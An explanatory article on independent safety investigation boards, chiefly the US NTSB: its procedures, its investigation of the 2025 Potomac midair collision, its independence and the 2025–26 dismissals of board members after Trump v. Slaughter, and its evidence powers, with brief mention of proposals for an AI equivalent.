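# Independent safety investigation boards and proposals for an AI equivalent

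## What a safety investigation board does

A safety investigation board is a public body that investigates accidents solely to prevent future ones. It does not regulate or punish. Many countries have one for aviation, and some have a single board for several kinds of transport. The best known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress created within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated from the department in 1974. It now covers civil aviation, railways, transit, highways, shipping, pipelines and commercial space flight. Proposals for a similar board for artificial intelligence date back to 2016, and the idea appeared in bills in the US Congress in the autumn of 2026.

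The NTSB is small for so wide a remit. It had 416 staff on 30 September 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It spends about $145 million a year, roughly three quarters of it on pay. For 2027 the president has requested the same amount plus a one-off $42 million to move the headquarters. The NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year. It also takes part in some 450 foreign investigations through accredited representatives, the people one state sends to another state's air accident investigation. The domestic cases alone come to about three a year for every employee, including those who don't investigate, so only a minority can get the long public treatment described below.

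### How a board differs from other investigators

A serious accident can lead to several inquiries at once. They are easiest to tell apart by what each seeks and what it can order. The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 led to most kinds. At about 8:48 that evening, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a pilot's annual evaluation flight struck an American Airlines regional jet arriving from Wichita. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River half a mile from Reagan National Airport, and all 67 people aboard died.

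The regulator in this case is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules and can give orders. It also enforces the rules, certifies aircraft and operators, and runs the country's air traffic control, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*. The FAA can close a helicopter route itself, while the NTSB can only ask it to. If the FAA had investigated the Washington collision, it would have had to investigate its own controllers and route map.

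The NTSB leaves it to the police to look for a crime and someone to charge. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, local police or the FBI take the lead once a transport disaster turns out to be a criminal act. In the Potomac investigation, the NTSB stayed in charge while FBI evidence and dive teams helped collect and preserve evidence.

A civil court decides who must pay whom, and it can enforce the payment. The NTSB keeps litigation at a distance while it works. Lawyers for victims' families may not join the investigating team, and Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* describes how judges have upheld the exclusion even against claimants who complained that taking an engine apart spoiled their evidence. The judges reasoned that the board's job is to determine probable cause, and that civil liability is somebody else's. (What a court may later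 do with the board's report is a separate question, with its own rules.)

A public inquiry more closely resembles a safety board. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, a minister sets one up for a particular event and fixes its terms of reference. It can compel witnesses and, like a safety board, has no power to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. But it disbands once it has reported, while a board keeps its engineers, laboratories and files on earlier accidents, and can follow up on its advice.

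An organisation can also investigate itself. A company or an army can order its own people to change, which no board can do, but it also decides how thorough its investigation will be. The US Army investigated the Washington collision itself and released its findings in October 2026, eight months after the NTSB had finished. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) quoted the Army's conclusion that there had been "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management".

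The NTSB does not fit the definition perfectly, because it acts as a kind of court when pilots and mariners appeal against penalties and licence decisions by the FAA and the Coast Guard. It cannot start an enforcement action itself.

### The international rule

In aviation, an international standard separates prevention from blame. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, obliges a state to hold an inquiry when another member state's aircraft has a serious accident on its territory. Annex 13 to the convention governs these inquiries. Its paragraph 3.1, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes "the prevention of accidents and incidents" the sole objective of an investigation and adds that the purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability". States have copied this sentence into their own law, and a British order of 2000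 repeats it almost word for word under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

People may still assign blame. But the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that looks after the convention, states in its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) that Annex 13 requires proceedings for that purpose to be separate from the safety investigation. This is because a mechanic who fears that they will lose their licence or be sued for an honest answer has good reason to keep quiet.

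Annex 13 also sets a timetable, which ICAO's *Accident Investigation* summarises. The investigating state sends ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days of the accident, unless it has already filed a data report, and it may keep the preliminary report confidential. It publishes the final report as soon as it can and, if possible, within twelve months. If it misses that date, it must publish an interim statement on every anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues raised so far. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each appoint an accredited representative. A state that lost many citizens has fewer rights, but its expert may visit the scene, see the facts cleared for release and receive the final report.

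The twelve months are a target, and the NTSB itself aims for 12 to 24. In the Washington case, it published a preliminary report 41 days after the collision and adopted the final report on 27 January 2026, two days before the one-year mark. The staff worked through the longest government shutdown on record, and board member Todd Inman said afterwards that they had worked to an expedited timeline.

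### From notification to the board's vote

An NTSB investigation starts when someone notifies the agency of an accident and the head of the relevant office decides whether to launch. For a major accident, a "go team" of specialists travels to the site with a board member, chosen by rota. The board member acts as the main spokesperson there, according to guidance from the NTSB (2024). Inman had this role at the Potomac.

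Investigators then gather facts in groups organised by subject. The NTSB formed 13 groups for the Washington collision, including ones for aircraft systems, air traffic control, operations and human performance (Francis, 2026, *Preventing the Next Tragedy*). Each group has an NTSB chair and can include technical staff from the companies and agencies involved, which the NTSB calls parties. The groups collect recorder data, logs, wreckage and interviews. Small details can be telling evidence. About four minutes before the collision, the helicopter's voice recorder picked up one pilot giving their height as three hundred and the other answering "got you at four". Investigators later examined how inaccurate the helicopter's altimeters could be and still count as serviceable.

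Each group chair then writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public docket, the open file of evidence for the case. The Washington docket runs to more than 19,000 pages. The NTSB may also hold an investigative hearing, as it did in this case from 30 July to 1 August 2025. Witnesses testify under oath, and only NTSB staff, board members and the parties may question them. The NTSB describes the hearing as fact-finding that does not assign fault or blame. The docket is arguably the most valuable part of the process for outsiders, because anyone who doubts the board's conclusions can check the evidence behind them.

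Investigators then analyze the evidence. The parties may submit proposed findings, which also go into the docket, but under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System* they take no part in the analysis or the writing. In the Washington case, investigators spent much of this stage working out what would have prevented the collision. The airliner's collision-avoidance system had worked as designed, but it is designed to suppress its strongest warnings, which tell a crew to climb or descend, when the aircraft is close to the ground. When investigators simulated the accident with a newer system and a lower cut-off height, the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. They also tested ADS-B In, equipment that receives the position broadcasts aircraft must already make near busy airports (ADS-B Out) and shows them to the pilots. With a warning system that used ADS-B In, the jet's crew could have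 had a first alert about the helicopter 59 seconds before impact.

Staff write up the analysis as a draft report. In many cases the director of the relevant office approves it, but important reports go to the board, which has five seats that the president fills with the Senate's consent. In her opening remarks on the Washington case, Homendy (2026), who chairs the board, explained that federal law requires the meeting to be public and that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time. The three members who sat that day approved 74 findings, 50 safety recommendations and a statement of probable cause.

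Probable cause is the NTSB's formal statement of why an accident happened, not a finding of legal fault. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the FAA's failures first. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had failed to review its routes and its own data regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The next cause listed is the air traffic system's excessive reliance on pilots keeping apart by eye. The later causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, a control tower overloaded because one controller was covering two positions, and the Army's failure to make sure that its pilots knew about altimeter error. That last failure led the crew to fly above the route's maximum height.

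The order is deliberate. In a statement attached to the report, Homendy argued that human error in a complex system is a consequence of deeper failures, and she quoted an investigators' definition of root cause as "the thing that you have to change so it doesn't happen again". The history supports the board's choice, although a different body could have begun with the crew on the same facts. AP reported from the meeting that the route left at most 75 feet between a helicopter and a plane landing on the secondary runway, that a very similar near miss had happened there in 2013, and that the FAA had turned down a regional supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic at the airport.

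Still, the distinction between cause and blame is less clear at a board meeting than in principle. Homendy told the meeting that "we should be angry", and the sister of one victim spoke of negligence. The board had named organisations and described what they failed to do, but it had not attached any consequence to those failures.

### Recommendations, and the power the board lacks

A safety recommendation is a published request that a named body change something. Of the 50 in the Washington case, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. The rest went to a military aviation policy board, the Department of Transportation, that department's inspector general and a body that writes technical standards. The NTSB can issue a recommendation before an investigation ends. In March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision, it sent the FAA two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route,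 and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous stretch from its charts. The NTSB publicly grades each response, and it rated this one as exceeding what it had asked for. The NTSB deserves only part of the credit, because the FAA had already restricted the airspace straight after the accident.

Regulators often fail to act on a board's recommendations. Homendy recalled that the NTSB issued 40 recommendations after two earlier airline disasters, in 2001 and 2009, and that the FAA took no action on 13 of those it received. The NTSB had also urged the use of ADS-B In since 2008, but the FAA had never required it. Homendy wrote that the new recommendations were voluntary too, and were "simply words on a page" unless somebody acted on them.

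So the argument moved to Congress, where the main dispute was over who could claim the board's authority. In December 2025 the Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The Pentagon withdrew its support, and in February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed under the House's fast-track procedure. By then, House committee leaders of both parties had introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act. Its sponsors said it addressed every NTSB recommendation, according to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*.

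The NTSB disagreed. It published a side-by-side comparison and wrote to the committees that it could not support the bill as it stood. The bill would have had the FAA draft a rule on the best locator technology instead of requiring ADS-B In, and it exempted business jets and small planes in parts of the airspace. Homendy told reporters, according to WTOP, that calling these provisions the NTSB's recommendations was "not factually accurate". Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, argued that ADS-B In was still an emerging technology, that fitting it to about 5,500 airliners faced technical barriers, and that Congress should not tie aviation to a single device. Other members objected to the cost, according to AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*.

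The board was factually right about the February text, and the sponsors in effect conceded this by rewriting the bill. In March the NTSB judged that the revised version largely required what it had recommended (Reuters, *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms*, 2026). The House passed its bill in April, 396 to 10. The two chambers then failed for months to reconcile their versions, and by July Homendy was publicly urging them to act (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, alongside victims' families, announced an agreement in principle on 17 November (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*, 2026). It includes the ADS-B In requirement. At the start of December 2026, ten months after the board's vote, negotiators had still not settled the provisions on military aircraft,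 and no bill had become law.

The board could not compel the FAA, the Army or Congress to act. Its influence came from having done the work and from its willingness to publicly correct others who misdescribed it. Late in November 2026, Homendy disclosed that the Army might resume helicopter training near the airport as early as 1 December. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights near location of deadly Washington, D.C* reported that the decision lay with the FAA, which had not yet received a formal request. After members of Congress and the NTSB objected, the Army told lawmakers that it would hold off. An Army official gave January as the new target, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

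## How a board is kept independent

The NTSB listed the FAA's failures first among the causes of the Washington collision, and then contradicted the sponsors of a bill in Congress about what the board had recommended. A board can do this more easily when the people it criticises can't edit its reports, cut off its funding or dismiss its members.

The regulator has the most obvious motive to interfere, because an accident report often covers the regulator's own rules. The usual protection is to put the board in a separate agency, so that no official is responsible for both. Keeping the board independent of industry is harder, because it needs people who understand aircraft, and most of them have worked for an airline, a manufacturer or the armed forces. Conflict-of-interest rules and limits on what companies may do inside an investigation help.

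Pressure can also come from the government of the day, which chooses the members, proposes the budget and may have its own view of an accident. The day after the Washington collision, President Trump suggested that diversity policies at the FAA were to blame. A year later the board explained the collision quite differently. Fixed terms, party balance and limits on dismissal are meant to let members reach such a conclusion without fear of losing their jobs.

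### Leaving the Department of Transportation

For its first eight years, the NTSB was part of the Department of Transportation, as was the FAA. The board reached its own conclusions, but it depended on the department for administration while investigating the FAA. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated the board from the department on 1 April 1975.

Congress addressed this conflict of interest in the Act's findings. A safety board has to review other agencies' practices and sometimes reach conclusions that embarrass their officials. Congress found that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from all the others. The findings include no example of the department altering a report or blocking an investigation.

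In the best-known dispute of those years, the FAA disregarded the board's advice. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door's locking mechanism, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA ordered neither and left the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to arrange repairs with the airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 outside Paris, killing all 346 people aboard. The 1974 Act would not have prevented this, since the board's advice remained voluntary, but after 1975 the board was no longer in the same department as the FAA.

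### What the American statute provides

Under section 1111 of title 49 of the US Code, no more than three of the board's five members may come from one political party. At least three must have professional standing in a field such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors or transport regulation.

Terms last five years, and anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the departed member's term. If members serve their full terms, a new president inherits a board that others chose and replaces it gradually. A member whose term has run out may stay until a successor takes over. This avoids empty seats, but how long that member stays depends on when the president acts to fill the seat.

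The strongest protection against the White House was a for-cause removal rule, which allows the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and not for reaching conclusions the president dislikes.

The chair needs a separate Senate vote and holds the post for three years, up from two before 2018. The chair supervises staff, distributes work and controls spending, within policies that the whole board sets, so a president who wanted to influence the agency would gain most by choosing the chair. Some smaller rules spread power among the members. Each member picks their own office staff. Members may discuss business in private only if they take no vote, the board's general counsel attends and at least one member of each party represented on the board is present. They must later publish who attended and a summary of what they discussed. The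 board needs a quorum of three members to exercise its powers.

Section 1111 does not bar industry people from serving on the board. The next section covers special boards of inquiry, a rarely needed alternative for air accidents, and bars their public members from having a financial interest in an aviation business involved in the accident. For ordinary board members, Congress relied on the general federal ethics laws.

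Most federal agencies must clear their budget requests and testimony with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's budget. Under Section 1113, as published on govinfo, the NTSB sends its budget requests to the president and Congress at the same time, and no other part of government may require prior approval. The same applies to its legislative proposals, testimony and comments on bills. This allowed the board to tell House committees in February 2026, without asking the administration's permission, that it could not support the ALERT Act.

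Congress can compare the board's budget request with the president's proposal, but this does not guarantee the board any money, and Congress may still vote for less than either. The Chemical Safety Board, a similar body for industrial accidents, has survived several presidential budgets that would have ended its funding.

### Independence inside a ministry

Britain manages without most of these rules. Its Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) is part of the Department for Transport, which funds it. Its head, the Chief Inspector of Air Accidents, is a civil servant who reports to the transport secretary. The AAIB has no politically balanced panel and holds no public vote on its reports.

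Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, is a public corporation outside the transport ministry. The AAIB, which is part of the ministry, therefore doesn't share a department with the body it is most likely to criticise, unlike the NTSB before 1975. But it does share one with the ministers who make aviation policy.

Its protection comes from EU Regulation 996/2010, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the European Union. Article 4 requires each state to have a permanent investigation authority that is "functionally independent" of the bodies responsible for certification, licensing, air traffic control and the like, and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its task. Investigators may not seek or take instructions from anyone when conducting an investigation. The state must also give the authority a budget sufficient for its work.

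The European rule limits who may give investigators orders, so a state can keep them in a ministry as long as nobody there directs their cases. The rule does not list the grounds on which a government may dismiss the head of the authority. A minister who wanted a more compliant chief inspector would face political resistance and employment law, but no protection against dismissal like that in section 1111. Until recently, this difference made the American design look clearly stronger.

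### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

Alvin Brown, a Democrat appointed by President Biden, was vice chairman of the NTSB until 5 May 2025. That day Trent Morse, a White House personnel official, sent him a short email ending his board membership immediately. Morse gave no reason, according to *Brown v. Trump*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the lawsuit that followed. Experts could not recall a similar dismissal at the NTSB, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026).

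Brown sued on 4 June 2025, arguing that the president had broken the 1974 Act. The administration replied that the Act's limit on removal was unconstitutional. In December Brown added a claim of racial discrimination. He told Fortune (2025) that the administration had removed Black commissioners across the government while leaving others in place. The White House attributed Brown's removal to performance.

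The Senate filled Brown's seat before any court had ruled on his dismissal. It confirmed John DeLeeuw on 25 February by a party-line vote of 50 to 45, to serve out the term ending 31 December 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026). DeLeeuw was American Airlines' managing director of safety and had coordinated the airline's part in NTSB investigations for more than a decade, according to Ryan's *Senate Panel Advances DeLeeuw for NTSB Seat*.

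Whether DeLeeuw's appointment weakens the board's independence from industry depends on whether one worries more about members who lack experience or members who are too familiar with the industry. DeLeeuw has more than 19,000 flying hours and knows the process from the airline's side, and Homendy, who does not readily accept industry excuses, welcomed the nomination. The regional jet in the Washington collision was flying for American, but the board adopted its report a month before the Senate vote, so DeLeeuw had no part in it. The appointment also had precedent. Michael Graham, a member since 2020, had been a senior safety official at the aircraft maker Textron Aviation.

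On 6 March 2026 the White House dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, who had been the board's spokesman at the Potomac. His term had almost two years left. Inman said at first that nobody had given him a reason. The White House then cited reports of drinking at work and harassment of staff, among other things, according to Transport Topics' *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*. Inman denied the allegations and called the dismissal a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*).

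Brown was dismissed without any stated reason, which plainly failed the statutory for-cause test. In Inman's case, the White House alleged conduct that might well amount to neglect or malfeasance if it happened. Under the old law, a court could have examined the evidence and decided. Inman said he would fight the dismissal, but no court ruling on it has been reported, and by the summer the Supreme Court had made the evidence largely irrelevant.

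### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the commission despite a removal rule worded like the NTSB's. The case depended on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The Court reasoned then that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president did not need full control over the people who did it. Congress relied on that reasoning for dozens of later boards.

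Six justices overruled it. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out their argument, which starts from the first words of Article II of the Constitution, vesting "the executive power" in a single person, the president. Any officer who exercises that power therefore exercises the president's power and must answer to him. The president must also ensure that the laws are faithfully executed, a point DLA Piper (2026) highlights in its summary. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that a president can't supervise officers he can't remove.

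The majority also relied on history. When the first Congress created the executive departments in 1789, it specified what should happen to a department's papers if the president removed its head. The majority took this to show that Congress assumed the president had the power of removal. A democratic argument supports the same side. Voters cannot punish a commissioner who uses public power badly, but they can punish a president who could have dismissed that commissioner.

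Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, pointed out in dissent that no clause of the Constitution mentions dismissal by the president and that the convention that drafted it never debated the subject. The dissenters found a much wider range of opinion among the founders than the majority had, and they objected to upsetting an arrangement that Congress had used since it created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be different. The Court had protected its governors the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

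A safety board writes no rules for airlines and fines nobody, so at first sight it has a better claim to protection than the FTC. Brown's lawyers at the advocacy group Democracy Forward (2025) had built their brief on this, arguing that Congress may protect the members of expert bodies that "do not wield substantial executive power". The Court had still recognised that exception in its earlier decisions. But the exception came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and Roberts wrote that anything left of that case was overruled.

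The majority declined to define executive power fully, but it gave three examples: issuing regulations on private conduct, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. The NTSB has some similar powers. It hears appeals from pilots and mariners. It can issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over records) and go to federal court if someone disobeys. It can also order transport companies to answer written questions.

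On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's case. Writing for the conservative site RedState, Moore (2026), in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, reported that Friedrich found the firing had breached the statute, but ruled that the statute could not bind the president because the board's functions were executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse adds that she rejected the discrimination claim because the firing was neutral on its face. Brown may bring that claim again, but not the one based on the 1974 Act. Friedrich also dismissed a companion suit against DeLeeuw, and by mid-November the court's docket showed no appeal.

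This is one trial judge's decision and doesn't bind other courts, but it is the only ruling so far that applies *Slaughter* to a safety board. It rejected the board members' protection from removal even though the NTSB differs from the FTC about as much as a federal agency with legal powers can. For now, the president can remove NTSB members at will.

### What Congress can still protect

*Slaughter* did not change the NTSB's separation from the Department of Transportation. The transport secretary and the head of the FAA still have no authority over the board, and it still criticises them. In September 2026 it rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations from the Washington collision as unacceptable, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*. By then two members had lost their jobs and the Supreme Court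 had ruled. The dismissals had not visibly made the board timid towards the regulator, though it would be hard to tell if members were softening findings to keep their seats.

The rules on budgets and testimony also remain in the statute, but they protect the board less than before. Although the president still may not require the board to clear its testimony, he may now dismiss the member who gives it. The party limit is also weaker, because it restricts whom a president may appoint but not whom he may dismiss, and section 1111 does not require him to fill an empty seat. A president could therefore keep a board of three members from his own party without breaking the rule.

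Congress could try to restore members' protection from dismissal by taking away the powers that make a board executive. The NTSB could stop hearing licence appeals with little harm, because they are not part of accident investigation. Losing its subpoena power would be much more damaging, because companies could then refuse to hand over their records. And since the Court did not say where executive power ends, Congress could remove both powers and still lose in court. Anyone designing a new board, including the sponsors of the AI bills of autumn 2026, has to choose between giving it legal powers and protecting its members, without knowing exactly which powers would rule out that protection. Creating a board without a statute is riskier still. The government's cyber safety board was set up that way, and the administration dismissed all its members in January 2025.

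Procedural limits on a president's control are legally safer. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must act, and it suggests requiring quorums and supermajority votes. On a politically balanced board, a supermajority rule would mean that the president's party needed at least one vote from the other side. Senators can also refuse to confirm nominees. For a safety board, a law requiring the evidence to be public may protect its independence more than any of these. A president could still replace the people who vote on a report, but outsiders could see when the new members reached a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

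A quorum rule can also stop a board from working when too many seats are empty, and the NTSB is now close to that point. Graham announced in August 2026 that he would retire on 2 October (NTSB, 2026). Ryan (2026) calculated in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that this would leave three of the five seats filled unless another member joined first, and no new appointment appears to have followed. Three members are exactly a quorum, so one more resignation, illness or dismissal would leave the board unable to adopt a major report, although its staff could presumably go on collecting evidence. DeLeeuw's term ends on 31 December, but the holdover rule allows him to stay until the Senate confirms a successor.

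The staff do most of the investigating, and civil service law protects them from arbitrary dismissal. *Slaughter* was not about them, but Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and that the Court had made no exception for the civil service. Other precedents still protect federal employees. If courts weakened those too, a president could dismiss without cause the engineers who examine the wreckage and draft the findings, as well as the board's members.

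## How cases are chosen and evidence is obtained

The NTSB's engineers can examine wreckage only if someone tells them about the accident and they have legal authority to enter the site. Most of the rules on notification and site access are in a few sections of title 49 of the US Code and in regulations the board has issued under them.

### Which accidents the board investigates

In aviation, the NTSB has almost no choice about which accidents to investigate. Section 1132, in govinfo's text of the statute, requires it to investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft, including those that also involve a military aircraft. The NTSB therefore had to investigate the Washington collision, even though the Army was flying the helicopter. Section 1131 adds accidents involving government aircraft, except those that the armed forces or an intelligence agency operate.

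On the roads, the board investigates only the accidents it selects, alongside any state investigation. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, and an agency of 416 people could not investigate every crash. The board must investigate a railway accident that kills someone or causes substantial property damage, and a pipeline accident that does either of these or significantly harms the environment. At sea, it investigates any "major marine casualty", a term that the board and the Coast Guard's parent department define in joint regulations. The board may also investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem.

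Congress has adjusted these thresholds when they covered too many accidents. Until 2024, the board had to investigate every fatal railway accident and every accident involving a passenger train. Read literally, that included each collision with a car at a level crossing and each death of a trespasser on the tracks. The board can now choose whether to investigate most of these. It must still investigate a passenger train's collision at a crossing if the collision kills or seriously injures someone on board.

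For aircraft, the choice of cases depends heavily on the definition of "accident". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines it as an event in the operation of an aircraft, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Further definitions leave operators little room for judgement. A death counts if it follows within 30 days. Serious injuries include those that keep someone in hospital for more than 48 hours and broken bones, except simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose. Substantial damage must weaken the aircraft or affect how it flies, and must normally need major repair. Dented skin and an engine failure that damages only that engine don't count.

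These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but the board set them in advance, so an airline can't decide afterwards that a bad event was too minor to report. If NTSB staff classify a non-fatal event as an accident, the owner or operator can appeal to the board.

Drones have a different threshold from other aircraft. Under the current definition, a drone crash is an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, but damage to the drone itself counts only if the drone has an airworthiness certificate. Without that condition, the board might have to investigate every crash that damages a hobbyist's drone.

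A threshold based on harm excludes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The same regulation therefore lists serious incidents that operators must report even if nobody was hurt. These include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, a pilot too ill to fly, an airliner landing on the wrong runway, and some cases in which the collision-avoidance system tells a crew to climb or descend. The system suppresses those instructions near the ground, so a near miss there may not be reportable under that item.

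The operator must notify the nearest NTSB office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". It must also file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for an incident it files one only if the board asks. The board doesn't have to investigate an incident just because it was reported.

Railways must report certain accidents by fixed deadlines. According to CustomsMobile, a railroad must telephone a national response centre within two hours if, for example, a passenger or employee dies, or a damaged tank car releases hazardous material. It has four hours for certain other damaging accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of railroad accidents* (2014) counts a death only if it occurs within 24 hours of the accident, a much shorter period than for aircraft. That limit makes some sense for a rule about reporting quickly, but a count of victims based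 on it would miss later deaths.

Even with these thresholds, the NTSB can manage its caseload only because it can vary the effort it puts into each case. Under section 1131, the NTSB must investigate accidents or have them investigated, in whatever detail it prescribes. It can ask the transport secretary to have the facts gathered and then use that report to determine the cause itself, but only if nobody has alleged wrongdoing or inaction by the government. Under that condition, it probably could not have delegated the Washington collision to the FAA. Since 2024, the board has also had to explain to Congress why any report has taken more than two years, and then send an update every 90 days until the report is finished.

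### Getting in and taking things apart

An aircraft operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all its records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, even before any investigator arrives. Nobody may move the wreckage except to free people, protect the public or prevent further damage, and anyone who does so should sketch or photograph the original positions if possible. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the board releases it from that duty. These include documents written after the accident, such as an email sent the next morning, which may be the most revealing.

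Section 1134 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Inspections and autopsies*, sets out the powers of entry. An investigator who shows credentials and a written notice may enter property where the accident happened or where wreckage lies, and may do "anything necessary" to investigate. The investigator doesn't need a judge's permission first. Away from the site, investigators may inspect any related record, process or facility during reasonable hours. Congress added "including an electronic record" in 2018. The section doesn't mention copying records, but the board's regulations allow investigators to do so.

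The board may test any part of a civil aircraft involved in an accident, and it alone decides which test to run, who performs it and who may watch. This control matters most when a test destroys the evidence, because engineers can cut open a fractured bolt only once, and a manufacturer, an insurer and a victim's lawyer might each want it cut differently. For trains, ships and pipelines, the law also requires the board to avoid unnecessary interference with the owner's services. The board must carry out its tests promptly and make the results available. It can also order autopsies, with allowances for local laws that protect religious objections.

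Investigators often need the manufacturer's help to interpret modern evidence. A damaged recorder may hold thousands of readings in a proprietary format, and an investigator who has the memory chip still needs to know what each number means. In 2024 Congress gave the board the power to require operators and manufacturers to supply recorded information, whatever the board needs to interpret it, and design or performance data good enough for the board to run its own physics-based simulations. The board can require the same from a manufacturer's suppliers, subsidiaries and parent companies. This seems the most useful of the recent additions to its powers, because it lets the board check a company's explanation with a model that the company did not build.

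### Witnesses, subpoenas and the courts

Most interviews are voluntary, but section 1113 allows the board to hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas for testimony or evidence. The chair or the chair's delegate signs the subpoenas, so staff don't need a judge's approval or a vote of the members to issue one. The government's cyber safety board never had subpoena power.

If the recipient of a subpoena refuses to comply, the board must sue to enforce it in a federal district court where that person or company lives, is found or does business, according to govinfo's text of section 1113. If the court orders compliance and the recipient still refuses, the judge can punish the refusal as contempt. The board can enforce its orders and inspection notices in the same way. This process lets companies contest an unreasonable demand before anyone penalises them, but a company with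 good lawyers can also use it to gain time.

In aviation, the board can also sue to enforce the duties to notify it and to preserve wreckage, and the Attorney General can sue or prosecute at the board's request.

Subpoenas suit the investigation of a particular accident. For a wider safety problem, the board can publish a notice and order federal agencies, state and local authorities or transport companies to answer written questions by a deadline. It must then make the answers public. Among companies, this power covers only those that carry people or goods, so a manufacturer that only builds the vehicles appears to be exempt from it but still subject to subpoena.

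Sections 1113 and 1134 contain no exemption for trade secrets, but the law limits what the board may do with the trade secrets it obtains. On request, the board may share them with another federal agency or the relevant committee of Congress. It may also give them to a court that will keep them confidential. It may publish them to protect health and safety, but only after notifying the owner and giving the owner a chance to comment.

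British investigators have broadly similar powers under the Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018 and the European regulation that Britain kept. AAIB inspectors can enter the site and other relevant premises, take control of wreckage and recorders, summon witnesses and demand documents from operators, manufacturers and the regulator itself. They must generally also investigate serious incidents, which the NTSB may choose not to do.

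The two systems differ more in how they treat a refusal. In Britain, obstructing an inspector or ignoring a summons without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Someone who ignores an NTSB subpoena in the United States risks contempt only after losing in court, so the British threat is more immediate. However, a British conviction does not by itself produce the withheld document, while an American judge can order the person to hand it over and keep imposing penalties until they do.

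### Other investigators at the same scene

NTSB investigations have priority over those of other federal agencies, except in marine cases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Priority of NTSB investigations*, the NTSB has the first right to access wreckage and information and to interview witnesses, and it decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

Although the NTSB's investigations have priority over those of other federal agencies, section 1131 preserves those agencies' power to investigate and to get information directly from the people involved. It also requires the agencies and the board to exchange what they learn. The FAA can therefore look into a pilot's conduct while the NTSB looks into the crash. Other federal agencies may take part in the NTSB's investigation but not in its decision on probable cause. Priority applies only among federal bodies, and the Code of Federal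 Regulations recognises that state and local agencies may carry out work of their own. Under the same regulations, the NTSB won't routinely ask federal agencies for their enforcement records. This helps to keep the safety investigation separate from the search for violations, but it means the board goes without some evidence it might have found useful.

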